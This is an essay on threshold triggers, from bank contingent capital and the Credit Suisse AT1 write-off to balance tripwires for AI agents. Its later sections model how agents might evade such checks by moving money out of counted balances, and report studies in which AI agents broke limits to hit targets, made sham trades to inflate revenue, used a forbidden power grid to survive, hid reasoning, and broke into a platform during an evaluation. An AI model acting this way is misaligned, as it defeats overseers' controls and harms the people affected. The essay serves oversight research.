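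Another solution is to add a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a security that pays 1 if the debt converts and nothing otherwise. The trigger then uses both this security's price and the share price. If traders expect the debt of a bank worth 2.8 to convert, the share trades at 1.4 and the prediction security at 1. The rule could forbid conversion at that pair of prices. Traders who expected conversion would then be wrong, so only the share price of 1.8 would remain possible. This works in theory, but the second market needs enough trading to produce a reliable price.

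A more fundamental reply is that Prescott models a bank at a single moment, while in a real market the price can start to move before the trigger trips. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, showed that if prices adjust continuously, the problem of several possible prices largely disappears. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, independently reached the same conclusion and found an error in Sundaresan and Wang's proof.

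In their 2015 draft, they assume that a bank's value changes without sudden jumps and that traders can always see it. The share price must then be the same just before and just after conversion, because traders would have seen any jump coming and traded on it earlier. So the debt can convert only when a share in the converted bank is worth exactly the trigger price.

In Prescott's example with one new share, that happens when the bank's value falls to 3, because half of 3 is 1.5. At 3.2, a converted share would be worth 1.6, which is too high to trip the trigger. If conversion came only when the value reached 2.8, a converted share would be worth 1.4, and the price would already have fallen below 1.5. Conversion at 3 is therefore the only possible outcome.

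The contingent debt has to be worth its conversion value only at conversion itself, not at every earlier time as Sundaresan and Wang had assumed. Before conversion, the debt can be worth less and rise gradually as the trigger gets closer, so the bank can punish its shareholders after all.

This answers the objection only for debt whose conversion hurts shareholders. If conversion helps them, a fall in the share price can trip the trigger, which then pushes the price back up. Conversion helped shareholders in most of the bonds that banks had issued by 2015, because the terms favoured them over bondholders. In the extreme case, a complete write-off, the shareholder in Prescott's example would be left with the whole bank, and no price would fit the rule for any value above 1.5 and up to 2.5.

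Pennacchi and Tchistyi argue that even these bonds usually have a single consistent price if they have no repayment date, because the lump sum due at the end causes the problem. They cite a sample of 187 issues, of which 57.5% had no repayment date. Their model requires values to move without jumps, but stock exchanges close every night and weekend. Glasserman and Nouri accept that several prices remain possible if prices adjust only at intervals. Circularity is therefore a weaker objection to price triggers than it seemed in 2011, but a bank that runs into trouble on a Saturday is close to Prescott's example.

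### What traders did in the laboratory

No bank had issued a bond with a price trigger, so Douglas Davis, Oleg Korenok and Prescott tested the idea in a laboratory, with people trading for real money. In Prescott's summary, participants traded an asset by auction, and its underlying value changed if its price fell to the trigger. The value went up in some experiments and down in others, and in a baseline it did not change.

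With a trigger, prices moved away from the asset's underlying value, and the asset ended up less often with the traders who valued it most. The trigger also often tripped when the underlying value did not justify it, and for some ranges of values this happened more than 50% of the time.

The errors were less damaging when conversion diluted shareholders heavily, because they occurred mainly when the underlying value was just above the trigger. A bank just above the trigger is almost as weak as one just below it, so an unnecessary conversion may do little harm. The results show that people can become confused in the way the theory predicts. But the error rates may not carry over to a real stock market, because subjects in such experiments are typically students and a small auction has none of the professional traders who would watch a large bank's shares all day.

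### Requiring two triggers

The economist Robert McDonald proposed a dual trigger, which converts the debt only if both the bank's share price and an index of financial companies' share prices have fallen below set levels. In a general crisis, the debt converts so that the bank can stay in business, but a bank that gets into trouble while the rest are healthy goes through bankruptcy like any other company. The Squam Lake Group of financial economists proposed a similar combination, in which a measure from the bank's accounts would have to fall below a set level and regulators would have to declare a systemic crisis.

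Requiring both conditions reduces false positives. Suppose that in a given year the share-price condition is met for 5% of sound banks, and that the index falls below its trigger level in one year out of ten. If the two were unrelated, an average of 0.5% of sound banks would convert each year. The true figure would be higher because bank shares tend to fall together. However, the rule misses every bank that gets into trouble in a year when the index stays above its trigger level. Loan agreements with several covenants make the opposite trade-off, since a breach of any one counts.

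McDonald's rule doesn't remove the circularity in the bank's own share price. When the index is below its trigger level, the bank worth 2.8 in Prescott's example still has two possible prices. But this problem can arise only during a crisis, and a single bank's conversion would hardly move the index.

### Accounts that stayed healthy too long

A bank's recorded capital doesn't change when traders start to expect a conversion, except to the extent that the bank has to value its assets at market prices. Accounts therefore mostly avoid the circularity, but they have a poor record of revealing weak banks in time.

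The United States has used account-based triggers for banks since 1991. Under prompt corrective action, regulators must restrict what a bank does when its capital falls below certain thresholds, and must eventually shut it down if its capital keeps falling. Congress wanted to force regulators to close failing banks before the losses became too large for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors of failed banks.

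The losses should have been small if the accounts had been accurate and the regulators prompt. A regulator who closes a bank when its accounts show $100 million of assets and $98 million of debts expects everyone to be repaid. If the assets turn out to be worth only $76 million, the bank has a $22 million shortfall that its accounts did not show.

Actual shortfalls were about that size. Prescott calculates from FDIC figures that, by September 2011, losses in the recent crisis were 12.02% of the failed banks' assets. Without Washington Mutual, the average was 23.90%. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion of assets, roughly half the total for all the failed banks, and the FDIC avoided any loss on it by arranging its sale to J.P. Morgan Chase. Hurried asset sales probably caused some of the other banks' losses, but they are unlikely to explain all of a 24% shortfall.

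The trigger failed more completely at Washington Mutual, even though the bank's collapse cost the FDIC nothing. When regulators closed the bank on 25 September 2008, it had run out of cash but still counted as well capitalised, so it had not crossed any of the capital thresholds.

Accounts also give managers time to improve the figures. Lehman made itself look smaller at the end of a quarter by recording short-term loans as sales, a device called Repo 105. Pennacchi and Tchistyi cite three studies in which distressed banks pushed up their reported capital ratios. This could help explain why the average ratio of Haldane's troubled banks rose shortly before the crisis.

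An accounts trigger responds earlier if its threshold is higher. European Union rules require contingent debt to convert when a bank's core capital falls to 5.125% of its risk-weighted assets, while Switzerland chose 7%. A bank that starts at 12% reaches the Swiss threshold after losing five percentage points and the European one after losing almost seven. Martino, Perotti and Vos, in *The Swiss Job Undone*, report that experts widely consider the European trigger too low to help a bank recover. But even a 7% trigger doesn't help if a bank fails while its recorded capital is still well above that level.

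### Credit Suisse and the viability event

Switzerland tried to solve this by adding a supervisor's judgement. Its large banks issued Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a form of contingent capital, with both the 7% trigger and a second condition called a viability event. The Credit Suisse bonds would lose all their value if the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, decided this was necessary to prevent the bank's insolvency, or if the bank received public support to improve its capital. This let FINMA act before the accounts showed a problem.

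In March 2023 Credit Suisse's customers were withdrawing money so quickly that the authorities did not expect the bank to survive the weekend. On Sunday 19 March the Swiss government announced that a rival, UBS, would take it over. The regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion, although the bank's capital was above the 7% trigger and still met regulatory requirements. That day, the government changed an emergency ordinance to give FINMA explicit authority for the order.

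Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. Here the AT1 bondholders lost everything while the shareholders kept some value through the merger, and about 3,000 of the bondholders challenged the order.

On 1 October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled for the bondholders in the first of about 360 cases. Its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse had enough capital when FINMA gave the order. In the court's view, the central bank and the government had provided liquidity, which gave the bank cash to pay depositors but had no direct effect on its capital. The court also found no adequate legal basis for taking the bondholders' property, and held that the new article in the emergency ordinance was unconstitutional.

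The cdbf.ch commentary *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025) gives more of the court's reasoning. Credit Suisse itself had written in an email that Sunday afternoon that the bonds' terms did not permit a write-off. The government had guaranteed some losses, but the guarantee went to UBS. Because the bondholders hadn't negotiated the terms, the court interpreted unclear wording against Credit Suisse, which had issued the bonds.

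Martino and colleagues think this separates two things that go together in a crisis. Depositors run because they doubt that the bank is sound, and a bank that can survive only on poorly secured public loans has already exposed taxpayers to a loss. The commentary on cdbf.ch similarly argues that the market no longer believed Credit Suisse's capital was sufficient, whatever its accounts showed. The write-off and the government's CHF 9 billion guarantee gave UBS a cushion of about CHF 25 billion, without which it might have refused the merger or asked for a larger guarantee.

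Both commentaries make a persuasive economic case that Credit Suisse needed more capital. But the court was deciding only whether the conditions in the contract had been met, and investors had bought the bonds on those conditions. The bonds were trading at about 30% of face value before the weekend, so investors were aware of the danger.

The contract was partly to blame. Swiss law required a write-off before a bank received public assistance, but the clause in Credit Suisse's bonds was narrower. The court accepted that the clause fell short of the law but applied the clause anyway, because FINMA had not demanded a change before the bonds went on sale. Martino and colleagues suspect that the bank drafted it narrowly on purpose, since investors accept a lower interest rate if a write-off is less likely. They want the law to define the supervisor's power, so that the bank has no say in the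 wording.

They also argue that legal uncertainty had already caused delay. Credit Suisse suffered a severe run in 2022, but FINMA ordered the write-off only after the government gave it emergency powers. If courts may later overturn such orders, supervisors have another reason to wait.

### The appeal

The 2025 ruling is not final. FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's highest court, and UBS said it would too. According to finews.asia's *UBS to Appeal Court Ruling on Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, UBS wanted to protect the credibility of AT1 bonds as well as its own position. The lower court has suspended the other cases until the appeal ends, and it has yet to decide whether anyone must restore the bonds.

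The appeal was still pending before the Federal Supreme Court on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). But the court had already ruled in the government's favour in two other cases about the rescue. It first upheld the use of emergency powers, as Feller and Frey (2026) report in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, a sponsored article for their law firm. It then held that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026).

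In the bonus case, the higher court overturned a decision by the same lower court that had ruled for the bondholders. Bilanz reports that it criticised the lower court for interpreting the law too narrowly and ignoring the legislature's intent. Martino and colleagues criticise the AT1 ruling on much the same grounds. This is encouraging for FINMA, but the bonus case did not depend on the wording of the bonds, so the bondholders could still win on the terms of their contract.

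Swiss politicians disagree about how much discretion a supervisor should have. Blick's *Le renforcement de la Finma déchire la classe politique* (2026) reports that centre-right parties and business groups have criticised the government's plan to extend FINMA's powers.

### Late, circular or contestable

Washington Mutual and Credit Suisse both ran short of cash while their capital still met the rules. The capital triggers therefore had a worse flaw than lateness, since they measured something that was not yet the problem. A trigger based on withdrawals would have responded sooner, but depositors who knew about it might have rushed to withdraw before it tripped.

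A late trigger does the most harm when losses can grow unseen. But everyone can check whether it has tripped, so it makes a good last line of defence. If Credit Suisse's capital had fallen to 6%, nobody would have had to judge whether a viability event had occurred.

Circularity is a bigger problem when the trigger has a larger effect on what it measures. In Prescott's example, either outcome is possible across a range of 0.5 in the bank's value. If only a tenth of the debt converted, on the same terms, the range would shrink to 0.05. A price trigger that only led a supervisor to inspect the bank would have little circularity, because an inspection by itself hardly changes a share's value.

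Supervisors who act on prices face the same problem. Suppose a bank's share is worth 1.4 if nobody intervenes and 1.6 if the supervisor replaces its bad managers. The supervisor wants to intervene only in banks whose shares would otherwise be worth less than 1.5. If traders expect the intervention, they pay 1.6, which is also what they would pay for a sound bank. A supervisor reassured by that price would do nothing, and the price would fall to 1.4. Prescott, with Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein, showed in 2010 that in such cases there may be no price consistent with the supervisor's response to it. A supervisor needs some information that traders' expectations can't distort, such as the bank's own loan records.

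Prompt corrective action was meant to overcome supervisors' reluctance to act by leaving them little choice, but it could only be as timely as the accounts it relied on. The Swiss design let either the accounts or the supervisor trigger the write-off. That should catch more failing banks than McDonald's dual trigger, which needs two conditions at once. But the supervisor will be acting precisely when the accounts look healthy, and investors who lose money can cite those accounts in court.

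A trigger based on an agent's balance is most like one based on a bank's accounts, except that software can check the balance at any moment rather than at the end of each quarter. If the agent holds dollars or a reliable stablecoin, there is also no market price for expectations to distort. But the balance leaves out debts that have not come due.

Circularity could return if an agent held tokens whose value depended on its own business. Suppose it has 1,000 such tokens and will be shut down if their total value falls below $500. While traders expect it to keep operating, each token is worth $1, so the balance is $1,000. If they come to expect a shutdown, the price might drop to 40 cents, which would cut the balance to $400 and trigger the shutdown. Leaving such tokens out of the balance would prevent this.

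A person with the power to freeze an agent can respond to problems that don't appear in its balance, such as a stream of fraudulent invoices. The Credit Suisse ruling shows why the wording of that power matters to a company that hosts other people's agents. If the company's terms allow a freeze only when an agent is short of money, the owner of a well-funded agent could argue that the company had no right to freeze it. Terms that also list suspected fraud would give the company firmer grounds to act, though the owner could still dispute whether its suspicion was reasonable.

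## How would an AI agent respond to a balance threshold?

If a tripwire would interfere with an agent's task, the agent has a reason to keep its balance from crossing the threshold, much as borrowers and banks do. Nobody seems to have published a direct test in which researchers watch how agents manage money near a restriction threshold. In related experiments, some agents broke limits or distorted a measured result to reach a target, while others refused to do so.

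### Five predictions

The findings about loan covenants and bank rules suggest five ways in which agents might respond:

| Predicted response | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balances bunch on the safe side | An unusual number of agents sit just on the safe side, and the pile moves when the line moves | Balances spread smoothly across the line, or pile up on the restricted side |
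| Balances change around the measurement | A change shortly before each check reverses soon afterwards, and follows the check to a new date | The same pattern appears whenever the check takes place |
| Value moves into forms or accounts the rule does not count | The counted balance falls but the agent's total wealth does not | Total wealth falls by as much as the counted balance |
| Agents cut useful spending or bring it forward | Agents near a floor turn down purchases that similar agents with more slack make, and agents near a ceiling buy early | Slack makes no difference to what agents buy or when |
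| Agents dispute how to value their assets | Agents near a ceiling favour low values, and agents near a floor favour high ones | Valuation errors are as likely to hurt the agent as to help it |

*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) gives a theoretical parallel for the first prediction. In its model, the tax authority audits firms that report profits below a cutoff, and firms with higher profits bunch at the cutoff. The model would not explain reports that piled up below the cutoff, where firms are audited. As with loan covenants, though, bunching alone would not prove manipulation. An agent told to keep its balance below $10,000 might stop at $9,990 because it is following instructions.

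How much agents bunch at a threshold may depend on what happens when they cross it. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites research on a French wealth tax in which people bunched sharply at thresholds where they had to supply more information, but not where only the tax rate rose. By analogy, a threshold that triggers a review of an agent's records might cause more bunching than one that only raises its costs.

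The second prediction comes from banks' year-end dips, and Colombian officials do something similar with contracts. Purchases below a set value avoid the tender procedure, and the law allows additions of up to 50% after the award. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found that 48.9% of contracts just below the threshold later received an addition, compared with 44.1% of those just above it. Many contracts therefore cross the threshold after they have been awarded without a tender. This prediction applies only to periodic checks, because a tripwire that checks the balance continuously gives an agent no date to prepare for.

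The evidence for the third prediction is mixed. *Discretion at the Margin* also tested whether officials split large purchases into small ones. Purchases just below the threshold were no more likely than other small purchases to have a similar purchase by the same public body within 45 days. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2.0%, so splitting explained little of the bunching. By contrast, two-fifths of the wealthiest 0.01% in Colombia hid a third of their wealth offshore, according to a study cited in *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework*.

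An agent can also have good reasons to keep money outside its wallet. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared bank for agents, run by a program on a blockchain. Each agent spends from an account at the bank instead of holding its own tokens, which reduced idle money by 52–77% in the paper's experiments. A tripwire that counts only tokens in the wallet would miss these deposits, even if the agent made them only to save money. To detect evasion, an overseer would have to check whether agents near the threshold deposit more than agents far from it.

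The fourth prediction is that an agent might change what it buys to stay on the safe side of a threshold. Suppose an agent has $104, its floor is $100, and it could pay $10 for data that would let it complete a $30 job. Buying the data would earn it $20, but the agent might decline because its balance would first fall to $94 and trip the wire. Near a ceiling, the same agent might buy several months of server time before it needs any. Both responses can waste money, even though they hide nothing.

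The value of an agent's holdings can be disputed if they include anything besides cash. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency tied to the cost of computing, points out that the same balance in ordinary money buys different amounts of computing over time. Suppose an agent has $85 in cash and prepaid computing credits that cost $20, and the price of computing then halves. The agent has $105 if the rule values the credits at cost, and $95 if it uses the current price. The agent does better under the first method if $100 is a floor, and under the second if it is a ceiling.

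### How much money would an agent move?

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows why transfer costs matter. Suppose a ceiling restricts any agent whose balance exceeds it, and the restriction would cost the agent K dollars. An agent that earns $10 a day and would lose five days' earnings has a K of $50. Moving money out of the counted balance costs a fraction c of the amount. For an agent that is E dollars over the ceiling, moving the excess is worthwhile if

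$$cE < K, \quad\text{that is,}\quad E < \frac{K}{c}$$

| Cost of moving money (c) | Excess worth moving if K is $50 | Excess worth moving if K is $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | up to $1,000 | up to $6,000 |
| 2.3% | up to $2,174 | up to $13,043 |
| 0.1% | up to $50,000 | up to $300,000 |

The 2.3% fee comes from a 21-day deployment described in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026). Agents traded users' own funds on a public blockchain and paid 2.3% each time they swapped one token for another. If an agent must pay the same fee to bring the money back, every figure in the table halves.

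The model also predicts the pattern of balances an overseer would see. Suppose 1,000 agents have balances spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and the ceiling is $10,000. If K is $50 and transfers cost 5%, the 50 agents with between $10,000 and $11,000 reduce their balances to the ceiling, leaving a $1,000 gap above it. The other 450 agents above the ceiling accept the restriction. If transfers cost 0.1%, all 500 reduce their balances to the ceiling. An overseer who knows the cost of transfers could estimate K from the width of the gap.

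So far the model assumes that nobody notices. Let q be the chance that the overseer does, and P the further loss this causes the agent. Moving the money is then worthwhile if

$$E < \frac{K-qP}{c}$$

With K at $50, a transfer cost of 0.1% and a 10% chance of detection, a $300 penalty reduces the largest excess worth moving from $50,000 to $20,000. A $500 penalty reduces it to zero, however cheap transfers become.

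The same reasoning applies to a floor, except that the agent needs to bring money in. If borrowing for the duration of a check costs 1%, and being restricted would cost the agent $50, it can profitably borrow up to $5,000 to cover a shortfall. K, the cost of being restricted, could be much larger for a floor that stops the agent altogether, such as the survival floor in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, because the agent would lose everything it might have earned later.

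### How agents differ from firms

Agents can probably move money more cheaply than firms, and certainly faster than a firm can restructure its balance sheet. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list low fees among the attractions of cryptocurrency for agents' payments. They also want its supporters to measure those benefits against conventional payment systems, because so far supporters have mostly shown only that the payments work. The bottom row of the table, where moving money is cheap, does not apply to an agent that has to pay 2.3% to swap tokens.

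Accounts are also easier for an agent to obtain. A company usually has to register a new entity before it can hold assets there, but an agent can create more cryptocurrency wallets without registering anything.

Managers who falsify accounts can lose their jobs, pay fines or go to prison. None of this can happen to an agent, although its owner may be liable for what it does. In the model, the penalty P therefore deters an agent only if the agent gives weight to its owner's losses or to further restrictions on itself.

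Overseers have an advantage over lenders when an agent's funds are on a public blockchain, because anyone can follow transfers between addresses there, while a company's bank transfers are private. Tracing blockchain transfers can still be hard. The Bybit case in *AMLBench* (2026), a set of real incidents for testing how well AI agents trace funds, has about 2.62 million transfer records. One shopkeeping agent would generate far fewer, but an overseer must also work out which addresses belong to it.

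An overseer who runs the agent or hosts it may be able to read its logs, including its messages and some of its reasoning. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that purchasing agents under pressure to finish a task openly justified breaking the rules. It contrasts this with a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from a manager and then concealed its reasoning. Logs are a useful check, but an overseer can't assume that every agent will explain itself honestly.

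### Agents that break a limit to reach a target

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on numerical limits. It tested eight models in simulated economic jobs lasting 30 periods, with a memory of earlier periods. The performance target became harder every ten periods, except in a control group. One job was to manage investments without putting more than a set amount into a risky asset. Another was to set wages at or above a legal minimum of 2,320 yuan, although the final cost target implied a wage of 2,200 yuan.

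The control group never broke either limit. The other group obeyed both for the first ten periods, and then most of the models broke the investment limit as soon as they could no longer meet the target within it. The table gives the share of actions that broke each limit:

| Model | Investment limit, periods 11–20 | Investment limit, periods 21–30 | Minimum wage, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
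| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 76.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

The comparison with the control group is strong evidence that the rising target caused the breaches. But these agents exceeded the limit, whereas the bunching prediction was that agents would stop just short of it. This is probably because the simulation carried out the forbidden trades and scored them afterwards. A tripwire would have restricted an agent that crossed it, making the target even harder to reach.

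An overseer can't assume that an agent that respects one limit will respect another. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the investment limit almost every time but never paid an illegal wage. In a third job, which had a price ceiling, the rising target made no difference to seven of the eight models.

Asking the agent to break the rule is also an unreliable test. In separate one-off cases, none of the eight models exceeded the investment limit when the user explicitly asked them to. When given only a target for returns, two exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases. Ling and colleagues compare this to companies whose performance measures leave out a legal constraint.

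Some breaches have more ordinary causes than a conflict of goals. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents miss more of a user's explicit requirements.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, show how a group of agents can exceed a shared limit without any sign of a plan. A simulated customer asked five customer-service agents in turn for compensation, without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent could approve up to $20 on its own. The company's handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced the cap.

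Total payments to the customer exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of 60 runs with ten models, and in 47 of these, every payment was within the individual limit. In about two-thirds of the 48 runs, the agent that took the total over $40 could already see how much the customer had received. The agents explicitly acknowledged the cap in only one run. This looks more like inattention than evasion. After an AI agent repaired the workflow, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. A group of agents with separate wallets could also exceed a combined ceiling without intending to.

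### Agents that distort the measure

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents manipulate accounts. Six agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers. In the main experiment, each agent tried to maximise its net income over 90 days. Each model under test ran one roaster and never traded with or messaged the rival roaster.

The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at a price far above the market price. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the other roaster, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 of revenue, but the trade left neither firm better off.

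A target of $8,000 in net income led to a subtler version. Each roaster sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. The sale counted as profit at once, but the equally overpriced purchase counted as inventory, not an expense. One roaster later turned down real orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram. That fits the prediction that agents will sacrifice useful business to protect a measured figure.

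In a further version, the simulation marked leftover stock down to recent market prices at the end of the run. The next table gives the number of runs, out of three, with a two-way trade at an inflated price:

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target | Income target, stock marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
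| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marking down the stock made the original trade pointless, so the two GPT-6 Astra agents targeted the market price instead. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation rule would accept. This supports the prediction about valuation, although three runs per combination are too few for the exact frequencies to mean much.

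These trades also suggest an advantage of using a cash balance as the trigger. The buyers had 90 days to pay and the run lasted 30, so neither firm had to pay any cash. The trades inflated revenue and profit at almost no cost, but they would not have raised either firm's cash balance above a required minimum.

An agent may respond less if it has to work out the incentive for itself. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that chose from a menu of reports under different audit rules. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly chose the one with the highest payoff, even though that meant leaving things out under one rule and telling the truth under another. They were much worse at finding the best choice when they saw only a description of the rule. So an agent that reads "crossing this line will cost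 you $50" may respond differently from one that must calculate K and c.

### When running out ends the agent

An agent has more at stake when falling below a
 balance threshold shuts it down. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of a model in a simulation where each needed one unit of power per turn for 13 turns. They could share a battery or take ten units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The instructions forbade using the grid and stated that it would harm people. When power was scarce, all four could survive by sharing the battery equally.

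Across 570 runs with 11 models, nearly half of the models used the grid substantially more when power was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku and one of the Gemini models almost never used it, even when about to run out of power. Others used it often when they had plenty of power, so scarcity can't explain all the misconduct. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports attack rates above 80% under extreme scarcity in another simulation, but only among larger models. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

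*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) comes closest to testing agents at a balance floor. Groups of six GPT or DeepSeek agents started with 38 units of energy each. They lost three units a day, plus a small amount each time they used the model, and gained more by solving cybersecurity problems. An agent that reached zero was eliminated. Agents could give each other energy, but nobody told them to.

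In the main experiment, 34 gifts or loans went to agents that could not afford the next daily charge. Of these, 32 raised the recipient's balance to at least the amount of the charge, and 30 recipients were still running after it. The average transfer in the experiment was only about 1.6 units, so large transfers don't explain why so many recipients could cover the charge.

In another version, agents could still see their balances, but running out had no consequences. Four such groups made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in matched groups where agents stopped at zero. Transfers that kept another agent going fell from 12 to none, but all 12 had come from the two GPT groups, so this is weak evidence about agents in general. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference as long as agents still stopped at zero, so the actual consequence of running out mattered more than the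 instruction.

These agents were helping one another, and nothing in the rules discouraged it. Still, the result suggests that one agent may raise another's balance above a threshold, which would make that balance less useful to an overseer judging the second agent's own finances. Zhang and Shang also recorded 20 loans, counting only those with a transfer back within a day. A loan that short could get an agent past a daily check, although there is no sign that the agents borrowed for that purpose.

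Agents have also bypassed restrictions outside research on economic behaviour. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

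### Why agents might not respond like firms

All five predictions assume that restriction makes the agent worse off, as a breach does a borrower. But an agent trained to do what the person or company it acts for intends might treat a freeze as just another instruction. K and K/c would then both be zero, however little transfers cost.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same revenue target as GPT-6 Astra and refused the trade because it had "no real economic substance". GPT-6 Astra stopped trading at inflated prices when Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to its instructions, either a warning that an auditor would review every transaction or a statement that such trades were fraud and not allowed. The roaster's average revenue then fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, below the target. The model with q and P can explain why the warning worked, but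 not why the prohibition worked just as well, since the prohibition mentioned no penalty.

The original instructions had also told the agents that profit and costs were irrelevant and that the method was entirely their decision. One could argue that GPT-6 Astra did what it was told and that the instructions were at fault. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has a good way of testing whether an agent breaks constraints only because of its instructions. Each scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve a result and another that only describes what is at stake, so a violation in the second version can't be attributed to an order.

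But K can be positive even if the agent doesn't dislike restriction. If its task is to make a profit, a freeze that stops it trading makes it worse at that task. The overseer may also be someone other than the agent's principal. If a hosting company sets the tripwire, the owner may prefer that the agent keep trading, so an agent loyal to its owner could have good reason to avoid crossing the threshold.

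An agent could also come to avoid the threshold without intending to. Qu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent monitors its profits, failures and bans, tries changes to its own code or tactics, and keeps those that improve the results. If such a loop counted trips as failures, it would tend to keep any change that reduced them, including one that left more money outside the counted balance.

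### What a direct test would need

A useful experiment would give many agents the same simulated business and vary only the tripwire. One group could have a $5,000 ceiling, another an $8,000 ceiling, and a third a $5,000 line that only adds a note to a log. If bunching happens because agents avoid restriction, balances should pile up below $5,000 in the first group and below $8,000 in the second, with little or no bunching in the third.

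The researchers would also have to count everything the agents owned, in every account. Suppose two agents in the first group each earn $7,000 and finish with $4,990 in the wallet. One has sent the remaining $2,010 to its owner, while the other still controls that money somewhere the rule doesn't count. Only the second agent has evaded the ceiling, but the researchers couldn't tell that from the wallet balances alone.

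## Can the threshold itself cause harm?

A threshold can cause harm even if the agent never tries to get around it. People who deal with the agent may know what the threshold is, and some of them have reasons to act before the balance reaches it. American money market funds had this problem in March 2020.

### Leaving before the line

A money market fund lends out investors' cash for short periods and lets them withdraw on any day. Prime funds lend partly to banks and companies, whose debts can be hard to sell in a crisis. After a run on these funds in 2008, the SEC designed a tripwire for them, which took effect in October 2016. The tripwire depended on a fund's weekly liquid assets, mainly cash, government debt and securities that fall due within a week. If these dropped below 30% of its total assets, the fund could charge up to 2% on withdrawals or block them for up to 10 business days.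 Below 10%, it had to charge 1% unless its board decided otherwise.

Suppose a fund has $1 billion, of which $320 million is liquid. If investors withdraw $30 million and the fund pays them from its liquid assets, it has $290 million in liquid assets out of $970 million, or 29.9%, which is just below the 30% threshold. An investor who expects others to withdraw that much can leave today without a fee or risk paying a 2% fee tomorrow. Each withdrawal brings the fund closer to the threshold for the investors who remain.

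Between 6 and 26 March 2020, investors withdrew $143 billion from American prime money market funds, 19% of what the funds had held at the end of 2019. In *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, Cipriani and La Spada (2020) found that institutional investors left faster when a fund was closer to the liquid-asset threshold. A fund whose liquid assets were 10 percentage points lower lost an extra 1.1% of its money per day, or about 20% over the run. Because withdrawals use up liquid assets, Cipriani and La Spada measured each fund's liquid assets in late 2019, before the run began.

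A fund with few liquid assets is riskier in a crisis whatever its rules, which could explain the same pattern. Funds based in Europe allow a test, because only some of them could restrict withdrawals. The funds that could not do so lost 1.3 percentage points less per day, although their rules let them hold fewer liquid assets. Only nine funds were in this group, but Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared the run with that of 2008 and also concluded that the restrictions had made it worse.

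Individual investors paid no attention to the threshold. But they did withdraw from funds whose managers also ran institutional funds, and withdrew faster when the institutions did, so the threshold probably contributed to their withdrawals indirectly.

The threshold also discouraged fund managers from using the money they had set aside for withdrawals. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses SEC Amendments to Rules Governing Money Market Funds* (2023), the SEC thought managers had probably sold less liquid assets, perhaps at bad prices, to stay above it. The Cato Institute reports that Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion of assets from one of its funds and $391 million from another to keep them above 30%, and that Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its own.

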